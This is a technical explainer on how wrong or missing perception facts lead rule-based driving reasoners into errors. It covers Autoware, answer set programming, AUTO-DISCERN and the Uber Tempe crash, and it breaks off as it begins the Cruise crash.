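# How perception errors affect driving systems that reason from symbolic facts

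## How a driving system turns sensor data into facts and facts into decisions

An automated driving system uses measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) to control steering, braking and acceleration. In some systems, a perception module, made largely of trained neural networks, first turns the sensor data into statements about the scene, such as "a pedestrian is on the crossing". A reasoner then applies explicit rules to those statements to derive a driving decision, or a limit on one. The reasoner usually receives no other information about the road, so if a statement is false, it can apply every rule correctly and still send the car into an occupied crossing.

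The two steps are part of a longer process. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes its usual form, in which perception locates the objects, prediction forecasts how they will move, planning produces a trajectory for the car, and a controller carries it out. Most of the explicit rules are in planning, though a few appear earlier.

### One crossing, stage by stage

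Companies that run driverless cars publish little about the cars' software. But Autoware, an open-source driving system, has public documentation for every stage, so a reader can follow one scene from sensor data to decision. Suppose a car running Autoware approaches a crossing with a traffic light while a pedestrian is walking across.

Each sensor records only part of this scene. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, lidar captures three-dimensional geometry, cameras capture the colours of lights and the text of signs, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog or dust. The system therefore needs cameras to tell whether the light is red, or a radio message from the signal itself where a city has installed the equipment.

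The next step is detection. The default detector in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* is a neural network called CenterPoint, which searches the lidar points in a square reaching 76.8 metres from the car in each direction. It outputs a position, a shape, a class and a score for each object, and keeps only objects that score at least 0.35. The output doesn't include the pedestrian's posture or direction of gaze, so later stages don't have that information. A second, simpler detector removes the ground and whatever matches the stored map, groups the remaining points into clusters, and keeps the clusters that lie on mapped lanes. If the pedestrian scores 0.34 and forms no usable cluster, the object list omits them, although Autoware also passes the unlabelled obstacle points to planning separately.

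A tracker then links detections across frames, gives each object an ID and estimates its speed. It publishes ten times a second, and each time it extrapolates every object's position to the moment of publication. It keeps objects that one detector briefly misses and drops old tracks. The planner therefore receives extrapolated positions without the individual detections behind them.

Autoware processes traffic lights in a separate branch. It calculates from the map where each light should appear in the camera image, and when it has a route, it examines only the lights on that route. In this mode, it ignores any temporary signal that is missing from the map. A classifier reads the colour and any arrows, and another component marks lights that are hidden from the camera. A final component estimates the state of pedestrian signals that the cameras cannot see, so a fact such as "the pedestrian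 light is red" may be inferred without any camera having observed it.

According to ROS Index's *autoware_behavior_velocity_planner package from autoware_core repo*, the prediction module makes no forecast for pedestrians around a crossing when its pedestrian light is red.

The messages that reach the planning stage still contain many numbers. In the message format of Autoware's *Perception*, an object has a probability that it exists, a list of possible classes with a probability for each, a position and speed with error estimates, and several predicted paths, each with a confidence. A traffic light has a colour, a shape, a status and a confidence. Much of this information is lost when a rule turns the message into a decision. The rule in Autoware's *Traffic Light* picks the most reliable recognition result and places a stop point unless the colour is green or a matching arrow is lit. As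 documented, the rule uses nothing else in that result, so green has the same effect at a confidence of 0.55 as at 0.99.

Autoware's *Crosswalk* describes the module that decides whether the car yields to a pedestrian. The car yields only if the pedestrian light is green or unknown. The module then compares how long the car and the pedestrian each need to reach the point where their paths meet. In the documentation's example, the car may go first if its time plus 4 seconds is less than the pedestrian's, and it need not stop if the pedestrian's time plus 13 seconds is less than its own. Otherwise it stops. A car 6 seconds from the meeting point must stop for a pedestrian 8 seconds from it, because 6 + 4 exceeds 8. If the tracker had underestimated the walking speed and put the pedestrian 11 seconds away, the car would drive on.

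If the system decides to stop, the planner chooses a stopping point based on the stop line, the pedestrian's position and how hard the car can brake. The resulting plan represents the pedestrian only as a point on the path where the car's speed drops to zero.

A driving system also needs a default for when no statement about the light arrives. In *Traffic Light*, a car that has never found the signal treats this as permission to pass. In the more recently updated table in ROS Index, a real vehicle stops and only a simulated one goes. Neither default follows from the traffic code, so someone had to choose each one.

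### Predicates, facts and rules

Autoware's developers wrote these rules as ordinary code. Researchers who want a general-purpose solver to do the reasoning write them in logic, the source of most of the field's vocabulary.

A predicate is a named property or relation that can be true or false, such as `pedestrian_on_crossing`. A fact is a statement that applies a predicate to particular things. For example, `pedestrian_on_crossing(ped7, 12)` means that pedestrian ped7 is on the crossing in frame 12. A rule derives a conclusion from conditions. A default is a rule that normally holds but allows exceptions. Traffic law contains many defaults, such as the rule that a green light means go unless someone is still in the road.

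Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming that handles defaults well. *What Is Answer Set Programming?* (Lifschitz, 2008) describes it as declarative programming for difficult search problems. The programmer states the facts and rules, and a solver searches for the sets of conclusions consistent with them. The crossing example can be written in four lines of ASP.

```
light(green, 12).
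pedestrian_on_crossing(ped7, 12).
go(T) :- light(green, T), not ab(T).
ab(T) :- pedestrian_on_crossing(P, T).
```

The first two lines are facts. The sign `:-` means "if", and capital letters are variables that can take any matching value. The third line is the default rule that the car may go at time T if the light is green and the situation is not abnormal (`ab`). The fourth line is the exception, which makes the situation abnormal if any pedestrian is on the crossing. Here `not` is negation as failure, so `not ab(T)` holds when the solver cannot derive `ab(T)`.

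Clingo, a widely used solver, takes a set of facts and a set of rules and computes every answer set of the two together, as *User Guided Abductive Proof Generation for Answer Set Programming Queries (Extended Version)* (2022) explains. To test whether a set of statements is an answer set, we delete each rule containing a `not` condition that the set contradicts, then remove the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. The set is an answer set if it exactly matches the consequences of what is left. For example, the set containing the two facts and `ab(12)` contradicts `not ab(12)`, so we delete the third line. The remaining lines yield the two facts and `ab(12)` again, so this set is an answer set. A set with `go(12)` in place of `ab(12)` fails because the fourth line still produces `ab(12)`. The program therefore has one answer set, and `go(12)` is not in it. Without the second line,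 the only answer set contains `light(green, 12)` and `go(12)`, and the car may go.

The exception above only blocks the default, withholding `go(12)` without deriving that the car must not go. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) calls this a weak exception. A strong exception defeats the default's conclusion itself. A planner needs to distinguish the two, since a missing permission and a prohibition can lead to different behaviour downstream.

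### AUTO-DISCERN, a driving reasoner in ASP

Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021), in *AUTO-DISCERN*, built a full decision-maker for driving on this basis. Each fact describes a single frame: `self_speed(5, 1)` gives the car's own speed in frame 1, and `traffic_light(green, 1)` says that the light is green in that frame. Other facts describe the speed limit, the lanes, the signs and each detected object. The team expected deep learning to extract these facts from a camera picture about once a second, with readings from the other sensors alongside. The navigation system adds an intent, such as turning left or staying in the lane.

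The catalogue's 35 rules, sorted by action, came from driving manuals, existing datasets and the team's own knowledge of driving. Each action has conditions that suggest it and exceptions that rule it out. For instance, the car may not accelerate if it is above the speed limit, its lane is not clear or the light is red. The system then selects one of the remaining actions for the frame.

The team ran the rules with s(CASP). Unlike Clingo, this solver starts from a question ("does the car change lane to the left?") and works backwards through only the relevant rules, so it can print its chain of reasoning as a proof tree. In one published example, the car merges left into city traffic. The tree shows that the navigation intent called for a merge and that the left lane was clear. It also shows that the lane counted as clear because there was "no evidence" that it was not. This justification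 is sound as long as the perception module reports every car in the lane.

Kothawade and colleagues write that their system will in theory never make a wrong decision "as long as the rules are correct and system input is correct". To guard against misread speed limit signs, the system takes the lower of the limit it reads and a reasonable speed for the surroundings, so reading a 35 as an 85 does no harm in a city.

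The evaluation did not test the condition. The team ran the rules on constructed scenarios and on hand-annotated frames from KITTI, a dataset of recorded street driving. In this setup, which evaluators call oracle perception, the reasoner receives correct facts from a labeller or a simulator instead of the output of a perception module. The KITTI measurements are of speed. The rules took an average of 413 milliseconds per frame in the city and 106 on a campus. Of the 24 frames with individual timings, 6 took longer than the half second the team had set aside for reasoning. The paper also reports correct decisions in every case it tried where a learned system had failed, but it gives neither the number of cases nor an overall rate of correct decisions. AUTO-DISCERN is therefore decent evidence that a few dozen rules can express a lot of everyday driving, but it doesn't show how those rules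 behave on the output of a real detector.

### Other reasoners, and a name for the pattern

Besides a pure logic program, a reasoner can be a ranked list of rules, in which an emergency rule overrides a rule about efficiency. It can also be a formula, such as Autoware's comparison of two arrival times or a minimum safe distance to the car ahead, or a language model that reads a text description of the scene and replies with an action. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) combines forms in NS-Plan, a planner in which a language model reads the facts and proposes rules that an ASP solver then ranks. All of these forms are vulnerable to wrong or missing facts. For example, a distance formula with the wrong speed in it gives the wrong distance, and a language model cannot yield to a pedestrian whom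 the description omits.

In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz classified combinations of neural and symbolic AI and called this type Neuro | Symbolic. In this cascade, a neural network converts raw input such as pixels into symbols, and a symbolic reasoner then works on them. In Kautz's Symbolic[Neuro] type, a symbolic program instead calls a neural network as a subroutine, as the Go program AlphaGo does during its search. A pure cascade runs in one direction, so the reasoner cannot make the network process the input again.

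### Why engineers divide the work, and the alternative

Reasoning from symbolic facts makes a driving system's decisions easier to trace. In Autoware's *Driving through a crosswalk*, the display shows whether the light, the pedestrian or both caused a stop, so a developer who disagrees with the decision knows which module to inspect. The rules are also easy to change. Kothawade and colleagues point out that adapting a system to a country with different conventions takes new rules but no retraining, except to teach the perception module any signs that look different. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain*, Gilpin and Ilievski add that symbols let engineers connect sensor data to traffic regulations and common sense, which the two researchers expect to help in unfamiliar situations.

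*NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes the division to make formal proof easier. If the top layer is a deterministic program, engineers can apply model checking and theorem proving to it, which are hard to apply to a large neural network. The work is mostly a plan so far, with early results on video datasets and none on a moving car.

All of these benefits depend on the facts being true. A proof tree traces a decision back to the facts but doesn't show whether they are correct. A verified rule gives the right decision for the scene the facts describe, which may differ from the real one. Autoware lists as a limitation that its traffic-light rules depend on accurate perception.

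In pure end-to-end driving, a single neural network takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or steering commands, without producing a list of facts that a person could read or a rule could check. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla has replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, and the British company Wayve trains one network for the whole driving task. Tesla and Waymo executives disagree about this approach, though each is defending their own company's product. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, granted that the modular approach was much easier to debug but said that "codifying human values was really difficult". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, took the other side because even the best models still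 hallucinate and a car cannot undo a mistake by trying again.

The two designs are also less distinct than the argument implies. Some research systems called "end-to-end" keep recognisable perception and planning parts and train them together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that combines the two designs. Its perception part passes on both learned embeddings (long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning for a human reader) and explicit objects, attributes and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory. In principle, a pedestrian missing from the object list could still influence the trajectory through the embeddings. Waymo describes the checking layer only in outline, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would catch a trajectory that ran through such a pedestrian.

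## How one wrong fact changes a logical conclusion

A predicate error is a fact that is missing, invented, mislabelled, wrongly measured or out of date. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) builds on the definition in ISO 26262, a vehicle electronics safety standard, in which an error is a discrepancy between an observed value and the true one. For perception, the true value is what was on the road at that moment. Planning has no such ground truth, so people can agree that a fact was wrong but disagree about what the car should have done.

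The table gives a driving example of each kind of error.

| Error | On the road | What the reasoner receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed object | A pedestrian on the crossing | No fact about a pedestrian |
| Invented object | Steam from a manhole | An obstacle 20 metres ahead |
| Wrong class | A car at the back of a queue | A pile of debris |
| Wrong attribute | A car closing at 10 metres per second | The same car closing at 5 |
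| Wrong relation | A green light for the turning lane | A green light for the car's own lane |
| Confused identity | A car that has waited at a junction for some time | A car that has just arrived |
| Stale fact | A light that has just turned red | A green light |

An error in one attribute can make others wrong. In NS-Plan, each object fact includes a distance, a speed, a heading and a time to collision. An object 30 metres ahead and closing at 10 metres per second is 3 seconds away, but if the perception module estimates half that closing speed, the calculated time becomes 6 seconds. Wei and AbdAlmageed calculate this time using a prediction of the car's own speed, so one bad prediction can change the time to collision for every object in the frame.

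Relations between objects are often harder to get right than the objects themselves. Many traffic-light poles carry several groups of lights for different lanes and directions. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, found it relatively easy to detect a light's colour but harder to work out what the light meant. They simplified the problem by training a network to detect only whether a red light applied to their own car.

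When a rule depends on an object's history, the system must track that object's identity correctly. One rule in AUTO-DISCERN tells the self-driving car to brake at a four-way junction without signals unless it arrived first. Suppose a van briefly hides another car that arrived earlier, and the tracker gives that car a new ID when it reappears. Its recorded arrival time is now too late, so the rule no longer tells the self-driving car to brake. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* describes a similar scene, in which a turning car hides a cyclist who later reappears. Its system can assume by default that hidden objects persist. This keeps the system from missing the cyclist, but leaves it with an outdated fact if the cyclist has turned off while hidden.

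Facts also go out of date while the system is reasoning. Kothawade and colleagues planned a one-second cycle, so the facts behind each decision would be one second old when the decision takes effect and two seconds old when the next decision replaces it. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres in one second and 28 in two.

Evaluators sometimes group together errors that affect a symbolic reasoner differently. *Drive-P2D* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, has one label for faulty reasoning and another for cues, such as brake lights, that a model "overlooks or misjudges". In a logic program, overlooking a brake light leaves out a fact, while misjudging one can add a false fact, and these errors can have opposite effects on the decision. Investigators found several of the table's errors in the 2018 Tempe crash and among the causes of some Waymo recalls.

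### How a missed pedestrian becomes a reason to go

Consider a reasoner with three rules, where `ped(T)` means that a pedestrian is on the crossing in frame T.

```
go(T)   :- light(green, T), not ped(T).
stop(T) :- ped(T).
stop(T) :- light(red, T).
```

The car may go if the light is green and there is no pedestrian. It must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The table shows what the program derives in four cases.

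| On the road | Facts received | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green light, pedestrian | Green, pedestrian | Stop (correct) |
| Green light, pedestrian | Green | Go (dangerous) |
| Green light, nobody | Green, pedestrian | Stop (needless) |
| Green light, pedestrian | Red | Stop (correct, for the wrong reason) |

In the dangerous case, the missing fact removes the only reason to stop and also satisfies `not ped(T)`, one of the two conditions for going. The condition is satisfied because of negation as failure, the convention that a statement counts as false when the solver cannot derive it. The solver therefore cannot distinguish a crossing where the sensors had a clear view and found nobody from one where the detector failed.

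In the last row, the perception module mistakes the pedestrian's red coat for the traffic light, and the car still stops. But that outcome depends on the red reading replacing the green one. If the module outputs both colours but no pedestrian, the program derives both `go` and `stop`.

Negation as failure is closely related to the closed-world assumption, under which anything absent from the record is taken to be false. Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017) trace that assumption to Raymond Reiter's work on databases in the 1970s. It suits many databases well, such as the train timetable in Fodor's *Logic Programming Negation*, which lists a train from Stony Brook to New York at 9:10 and none at 9:14. Passengers rightly conclude that there is no 9:14 train, because the railway means the timetable to be complete. A list of detected pedestrians is complete only if the detector has missed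 nobody, and a driving system can't be sure of that.

AUTO-DISCERN relies throughout on the convention that a statement is false if the solver can't derive it. Only exceptions that the solver can derive block its rule for accelerating, for example, so a red light that the perception module misses can't stop the car from accelerating.

### Which errors change the decision

A fact is pivotal if changing it alone would change the decision. The small program has four possible scenes if the light is always red or green.

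| Scene | Is the pedestrian fact pivotal? | Is the light's colour pivotal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green, nobody crossing | Yes | Yes |
| Green, pedestrian crossing | Yes | No |
| Red, nobody crossing | No | Yes |
| Red, pedestrian crossing | No | No |

Missing a pedestrian is dangerous at a green light but harmless at a red one, where the car would move forward only if it also misread the light. Czarnecki and Kuwajima similarly argue that when a car fails to brake, harm depends on whether an obstacle is ahead, but not on the obstacle's colour. The colour can still matter earlier, because it may affect whether the camera detects the obstacle.

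Whether a fact is pivotal also depends on the rules. AUTO-DISCERN has a rule that makes the car brake for any object in its lane within stopping distance, so the car still brakes if the perception module labels the last car in a queue as debris. But another rule makes the car move left around an obstacle that isn't a vehicle, provided the left lane is clear. The same mistake could then send the car out alongside the queue when it should wait.

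Better driving rules can make a decision depend on more facts. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a green light only gives a car priority, and the car must still brake for another car stuck in the junction if it has room to do so. Whether it brakes therefore depends on detecting the stuck car. Failing to detect it would not change the decision of a cruder program that always goes on green.

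A small error rate per fact can produce a much larger error rate per scene. Suppose a scene has ten facts, each right 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all ten are right is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so about 9.6% of scenes contain at least one wrong fact. With a hundred facts, the figure is about 63%.

But most of those errors may leave the decision unchanged. If only two of the ten facts are pivotal, at least one of those two is wrong in about 2% of scenes. Combinations of other errors raise this rate slightly. In the scene with a red light and a pedestrian, neither fact is pivotal, but misreading the light as green and missing the pedestrian would together produce `go`. If the errors are independent, this happens once in 10,000 such scenes. It would happen much more often if low sun blinded the camera to both. The calculation also covers only a single moment, and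 an error that persists over many frames is usually more dangerous than one that lasts one frame.

An accuracy of 99% can mislead when the fact is rarely true. If a pedestrian is on the crossing in 1% of scenes, a module that never reports pedestrians is right 99% of the time. Kimbrell and colleagues found a similar effect in CARLA, a driving simulator, when they put animals on the road that were not in the detector's training data. The detector missed every animal, but its accuracy was still 93% in one simulated town and 94% in another because few frames contained an animal. For a rule that contains `not animal(T)`, the useful figure is how often the detector reports an animal when one is present.

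### Why a valid proof is no evidence for its premises

A valid proof can't make its input facts more likely to be true, because the solver would produce the same proof from those facts whether or not a pedestrian was on the crossing.

The program's proof of `go(12)` depends on two facts: the light is green and no pedestrian is present. If perception gets each fact right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right about 98% of the time. Printing the proof tree, checking it by machine or running the solver again doesn't change that figure. An investigator can still use the proof to decide where to look. If it depends on a failed search for a pedestrian, the next step is to check the sensor recordings.

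### When a false fact outranks a true one

Some real traffic rules override others. Suppose the local law allows a car to edge past a red light to make way for an ambulance. Two changes to the program express this exception, where `siren(T)` means that an emergency vehicle is directly behind the car.

```
stop(T) :- light(red, T), not siren(T).
go(T)   :- siren(T), not ped(T).
```

The first line replaces the old rule about red lights, and the second is new. Suppose the light is red, but the perception module mistakes a delivery van with a blue roof sign for an ambulance and adds the false fact `siren(12)`. The program still contains the correct fact `light(red, 12)`, but `siren(12)` blocks the rule that uses it. The program derives `go(12)`, and the car enters the junction. As long as the false siren fact remains, the colour of the light does not change the conclusion, so a perfect traffic-light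 detector would not help.

Facts that trigger high-ranking rules are often rare, so false alarms make up a larger share of the reports. Suppose an ambulance is behind the car in one scene out of 10,000, and the detector always reports it but also gives a false alarm in one scene out of 1,000. Over 10,000 scenes, the detector is right about 99.9% of the time, but about 10 of its 11 ambulance reports are false, and each false report wrongly triggers the override.

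NS-Plan ranks emergency avoidance above safety precautions, and both above legal compliance and efficiency. Under this order, a falsely detected obstacle close ahead can override a correct reason to keep moving. AUTO-DISCERN can rank other sensors above camera vision when they disagree. In the published example, a sensor detects a barrier close on the left that the vision system has missed, which gives the car a reason to change lane to the right. A false reading from that sensor would lead to the same manoeuvre unless an exception to the lane-change rule prevented it.

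Ranking one source above another assumes that it is more reliable. Kimbrell and colleagues let their logical rules overrule the traffic-light detector whenever the two disagreed. The rules' accuracy ranged from about 95% down to 70%, so they must sometimes have overruled the detector when it was correct. The ranking still helped overall in their simulations, where the detector was usually much less accurate than the rules.

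### When the facts contradict each other

Suppose the perception module reports both a green and a red light, and no pedestrian. A person would see a contradiction, but the solver treats `light(green, 12)` and `light(red, 12)` as two different facts. The original three-line program therefore derives both `go(12)` and `stop(12)`, and later software has to choose between the two actions.

A programmer can rule this out with a constraint.

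```
:- go(T), stop(T).
```

A rule with nothing before the `:-` eliminates every answer set that meets its conditions. Here it eliminates the only one, so the solver reports that the program has no answer set. The same happens if the facts contain both a statement and its explicit negation, which ASP writes with a minus sign. In his textbook *Answer Set Programming*, Lifschitz gives the program `p(1..2). -p(2..3).`, which asserts both `p(2)` and `-p(2)`. Because the program has no answer set, the solver also returns nothing about `p(1)`, even though nothing contradicts it. In a car, a contradiction about a parked van could likewise leave the solver with no decision about a pedestrian.

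*Answer Set Programming A Primer* notes that an earlier definition gave a contradictory program one answer set containing every statement and its negation. That set would include both `go(12)` and `stop(12)`, so it would be no more useful to a planner than no answer.

Handling the conflict with an ordinary rule doesn't guarantee an answer either. The driving rules listed in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) mark a scene as invalid if it contains both a reason to go and a reason to stop. The later rules that could apply require the scene not to be invalid, so the program can't derive that the car moves forward or that it stops. A reason to go combined with an obstacle has the same effect.

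A driving system therefore needs a fallback outside the solver for when no decision arrives, such as slowing to a stop or handing over to a human driver. Keeping the last decision makes the car act on outdated facts, although contradictions are often brief. In a closed-loop test, NS-Plan similarly kept its old rules when new ones failed a check. Its language model proposed new rules every 1.5 seconds and its solver made ten decisions a second, so one failure would keep the same rules in force for 3 seconds, or about 30 decisions.

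Another fallback is to try a different reasoner. In *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (2026), a symbolic solver answers questions about driving scenes from a structured description, and when it abstains, a language model tries instead. But the language model works from the same description, so if a pedestrian is left out, neither reasoner has that information. The evaluation used oracle perception and didn't test this case.

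The program can also catch contradictions, but only those the programmer anticipated. The rule `fault(T) :- light(green, T), light(red, T).` flags a light reported as both green and red, and adding `not fault(T)` to the conditions for going leaves `stop` as the only conclusion. A missed pedestrian is harder to catch because the remaining facts are usually consistent, which leaves the solver no contradiction to detect.

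### "Known to be clear" and its cost

Explicit negation makes the rule for going more cautious. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added it to logic programming because negation as failure alone could not deal directly with incomplete information. With explicit negation, a statement can be true, false or unknown. *Answer Set Programming A Primer* gives an example from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which an agent should cross a railway only if no train is approaching. If the rule uses `not train_approaches`, the agent crosses whenever it has failed to detect a train, whereas with `-train_approaches` it crosses only if it can establish that no train is approaching.

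The cautious version of the driving program has two main rules. Here `frame(T)` simply says that T is a current frame.

```
go(T)   :- light(green, T), -ped(T).
stop(T) :- frame(T), not go(T).
```

The car now needs a positive report that the crossing is clear before it can go. The second line still uses negation as failure, but the default is now safe because the car stops if the solver can't derive permission to go. A missing pedestrian fact is no longer enough to make the car go, and a missing light fact also makes it stop.

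Requiring an explicit `-ped(T)` (no pedestrian in frame T) helps only if the perception module bases that report on separate evidence, such as a lidar measurement of bare road surface across the whole crossing. Even with such evidence, the report can still be false. Lifschitz's textbook gives a standard form for writing the closed-world assumption as a rule, which for this predicate would be `-ped(T) :- frame(T), not ped(T).` Adding this rule brings back the original problem, because the crossing again counts as clear whenever the detector reports nobody.

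Explicit negation prevents some dangerous decisions but causes needless stops. Suppose a car approaches a green light 10,000 times, with a pedestrian on the crossing in 500 of them, and its detector misses 1% of pedestrians and reports no false ones. Under negation as failure, the car wrongly goes 5 times on average. Now suppose the perception module confirms 98% of the empty crossings as clear and wrongly reports 0.1% of the occupied ones as clear. Under explicit negation, the car wrongly goes 0.5 times on average, but it also stops at 190 empty crossings, or about 42 needless stops for each dangerous decision avoided. These figures are illustrative, but the pattern is general, since a parked van or heavy rain can prevent confirmation far more often than a pedestrian goes undetected.

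Some of those stops are themselves risky. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list being hit from behind among the hazards of automated speed control, and unintended hard braking among the hazardous behaviours. A car that slows early while it waits for confirmation reduces that risk, but its journey takes longer.

A less drastic option is to reason through each possibility. In ASP, the rule `ped(12) ; -ped(12).` means that a pedestrian either is or isn't there, without specifying which. Combined with a green light, the cautious program then has one answer set in which the car stops and another in which it goes. Under cautious reasoning, a conclusion counts only if it holds in every answer set, so the car has no permission to go. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* does something similar when another car's route is unknown, requiring a response that accounts for every possible route.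 Cautious reasoning treats an unlikely pedestrian the same as a likely one, which is one reason some researchers give the reasoner probabilities instead.

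## What crash and recall investigations show

Investigators and regulators have published accounts of several cases in which an automated car misjudged its surroundings. The most detailed cover an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023. Waymo has also filed a series of recall notices, each a few pages long.

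No public evidence suggests that any of these companies used a logic program like AUTO-DISCERN. But the accounts describe the software's conclusions about the scene, such as an object's label, and the actions that followed, so readers can check each case for a wrong fact, a wrong rule for responding to it, or both. A "rule" may be ordinary code or a preference learned in training. The cases can't show how often wrong facts cause harm, because nobody investigates errors that don't change the car's behaviour. They also can't show whether explicit logical rules would have done better.

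### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself along Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing the driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs what happened from the car's data.

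The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of travelling along that lane. An "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

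The woman's label changed many times.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the left lane |
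| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its way |

When the radar first detected her, she was in the middle of two left-turn lanes, roughly 110 metres from the car. Over the next four seconds, the software treated her as stationary whenever her label changed, and as traffic moving along the next lane whenever a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label persisted. It never predicted that she would cross, although the sensors kept detecting her further across the road.

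At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds, there was no longer room to do so, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

The software then held back braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and used it whenever the situation required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

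If the hazard was still there after the second had passed, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only when this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had already slowed a little for a planned right turn and was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman, who died.

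### The wrong label and the rules around it

In the Tempe crash, the software located the woman more than five seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian. Uber's rules turned this perception error into a wrong prediction. Two lines of ASP approximate those rules, where `has_goal` is true of vehicles and bicycles.

```
follows_lane(O, T) :- label(O, L, T), label(O, L, T-1), has_goal(L).
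static(O, T)       :- detected(O, T), not follows_lane(O, T).
```

The program predicts that an object will follow its lane if the object has kept the same label since the last frame and that label has a goal. Otherwise it treats the object as static. These two rules reproduce every lidar prediction in the table except the last, when a newly labelled bicycle received a lane path immediately. The second rule relies on negation as failure, so the program concludes that the woman is standing still only because it can't derive that she is following a lane. A logic program with these rules would have made the same mistake as Uber's system, though Uber's system was not a logic program.

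A correct label would have helped only if it had lasted. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either, but it could predict their paths from their observed velocity as long as it continued to detect them as pedestrians. According to the NTSB, the software failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and its design didn't account for jaywalkers. The wrong label was therefore also partly a result of the design.

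Uber later changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Repeated changes between "vehicle" and "bicycle" then do much less harm, because the positions still show a path across the road. Uber also removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash, and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up, from 5 to 20 m/s³. It reported no increase in false alarms after these changes, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

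Uber ran the Tempe sensor data through its September 2018 software and told the NTSB that this version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. It also labelled the woman correctly from 88 metres away, so the simulation doesn't show whether the better label or the better rules would have saved her.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the late prediction did more harm than the one-second delay. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it detected the emergency. If it had braked immediately, it would still have hit her at about 34 mph under its original limits, or about 23 mph under the later limit of 20 m/s³. It could have stopped in time within the original limits if it had started braking a little over two seconds before impact, when the software was predicting that she would travel along the next lane.

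The car had also lost an independent safeguard, because Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber later changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's system on.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The crash also required software failures, and the evidence indicates that the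 software had both a wrong fact and wrong rules. The rules seem more to blame, since Uber knew that the system's labels could be wrong but designed it to discard the evidence most likely to correct them.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Carrier Management (2024) reported that she survived.

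The main public record is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and then released. It includes a heavily redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) pieced together a fuller timeline from the same material. He recommends assuming that Quinn Emanuel and Exponent presented Cruise as favourably as they could.

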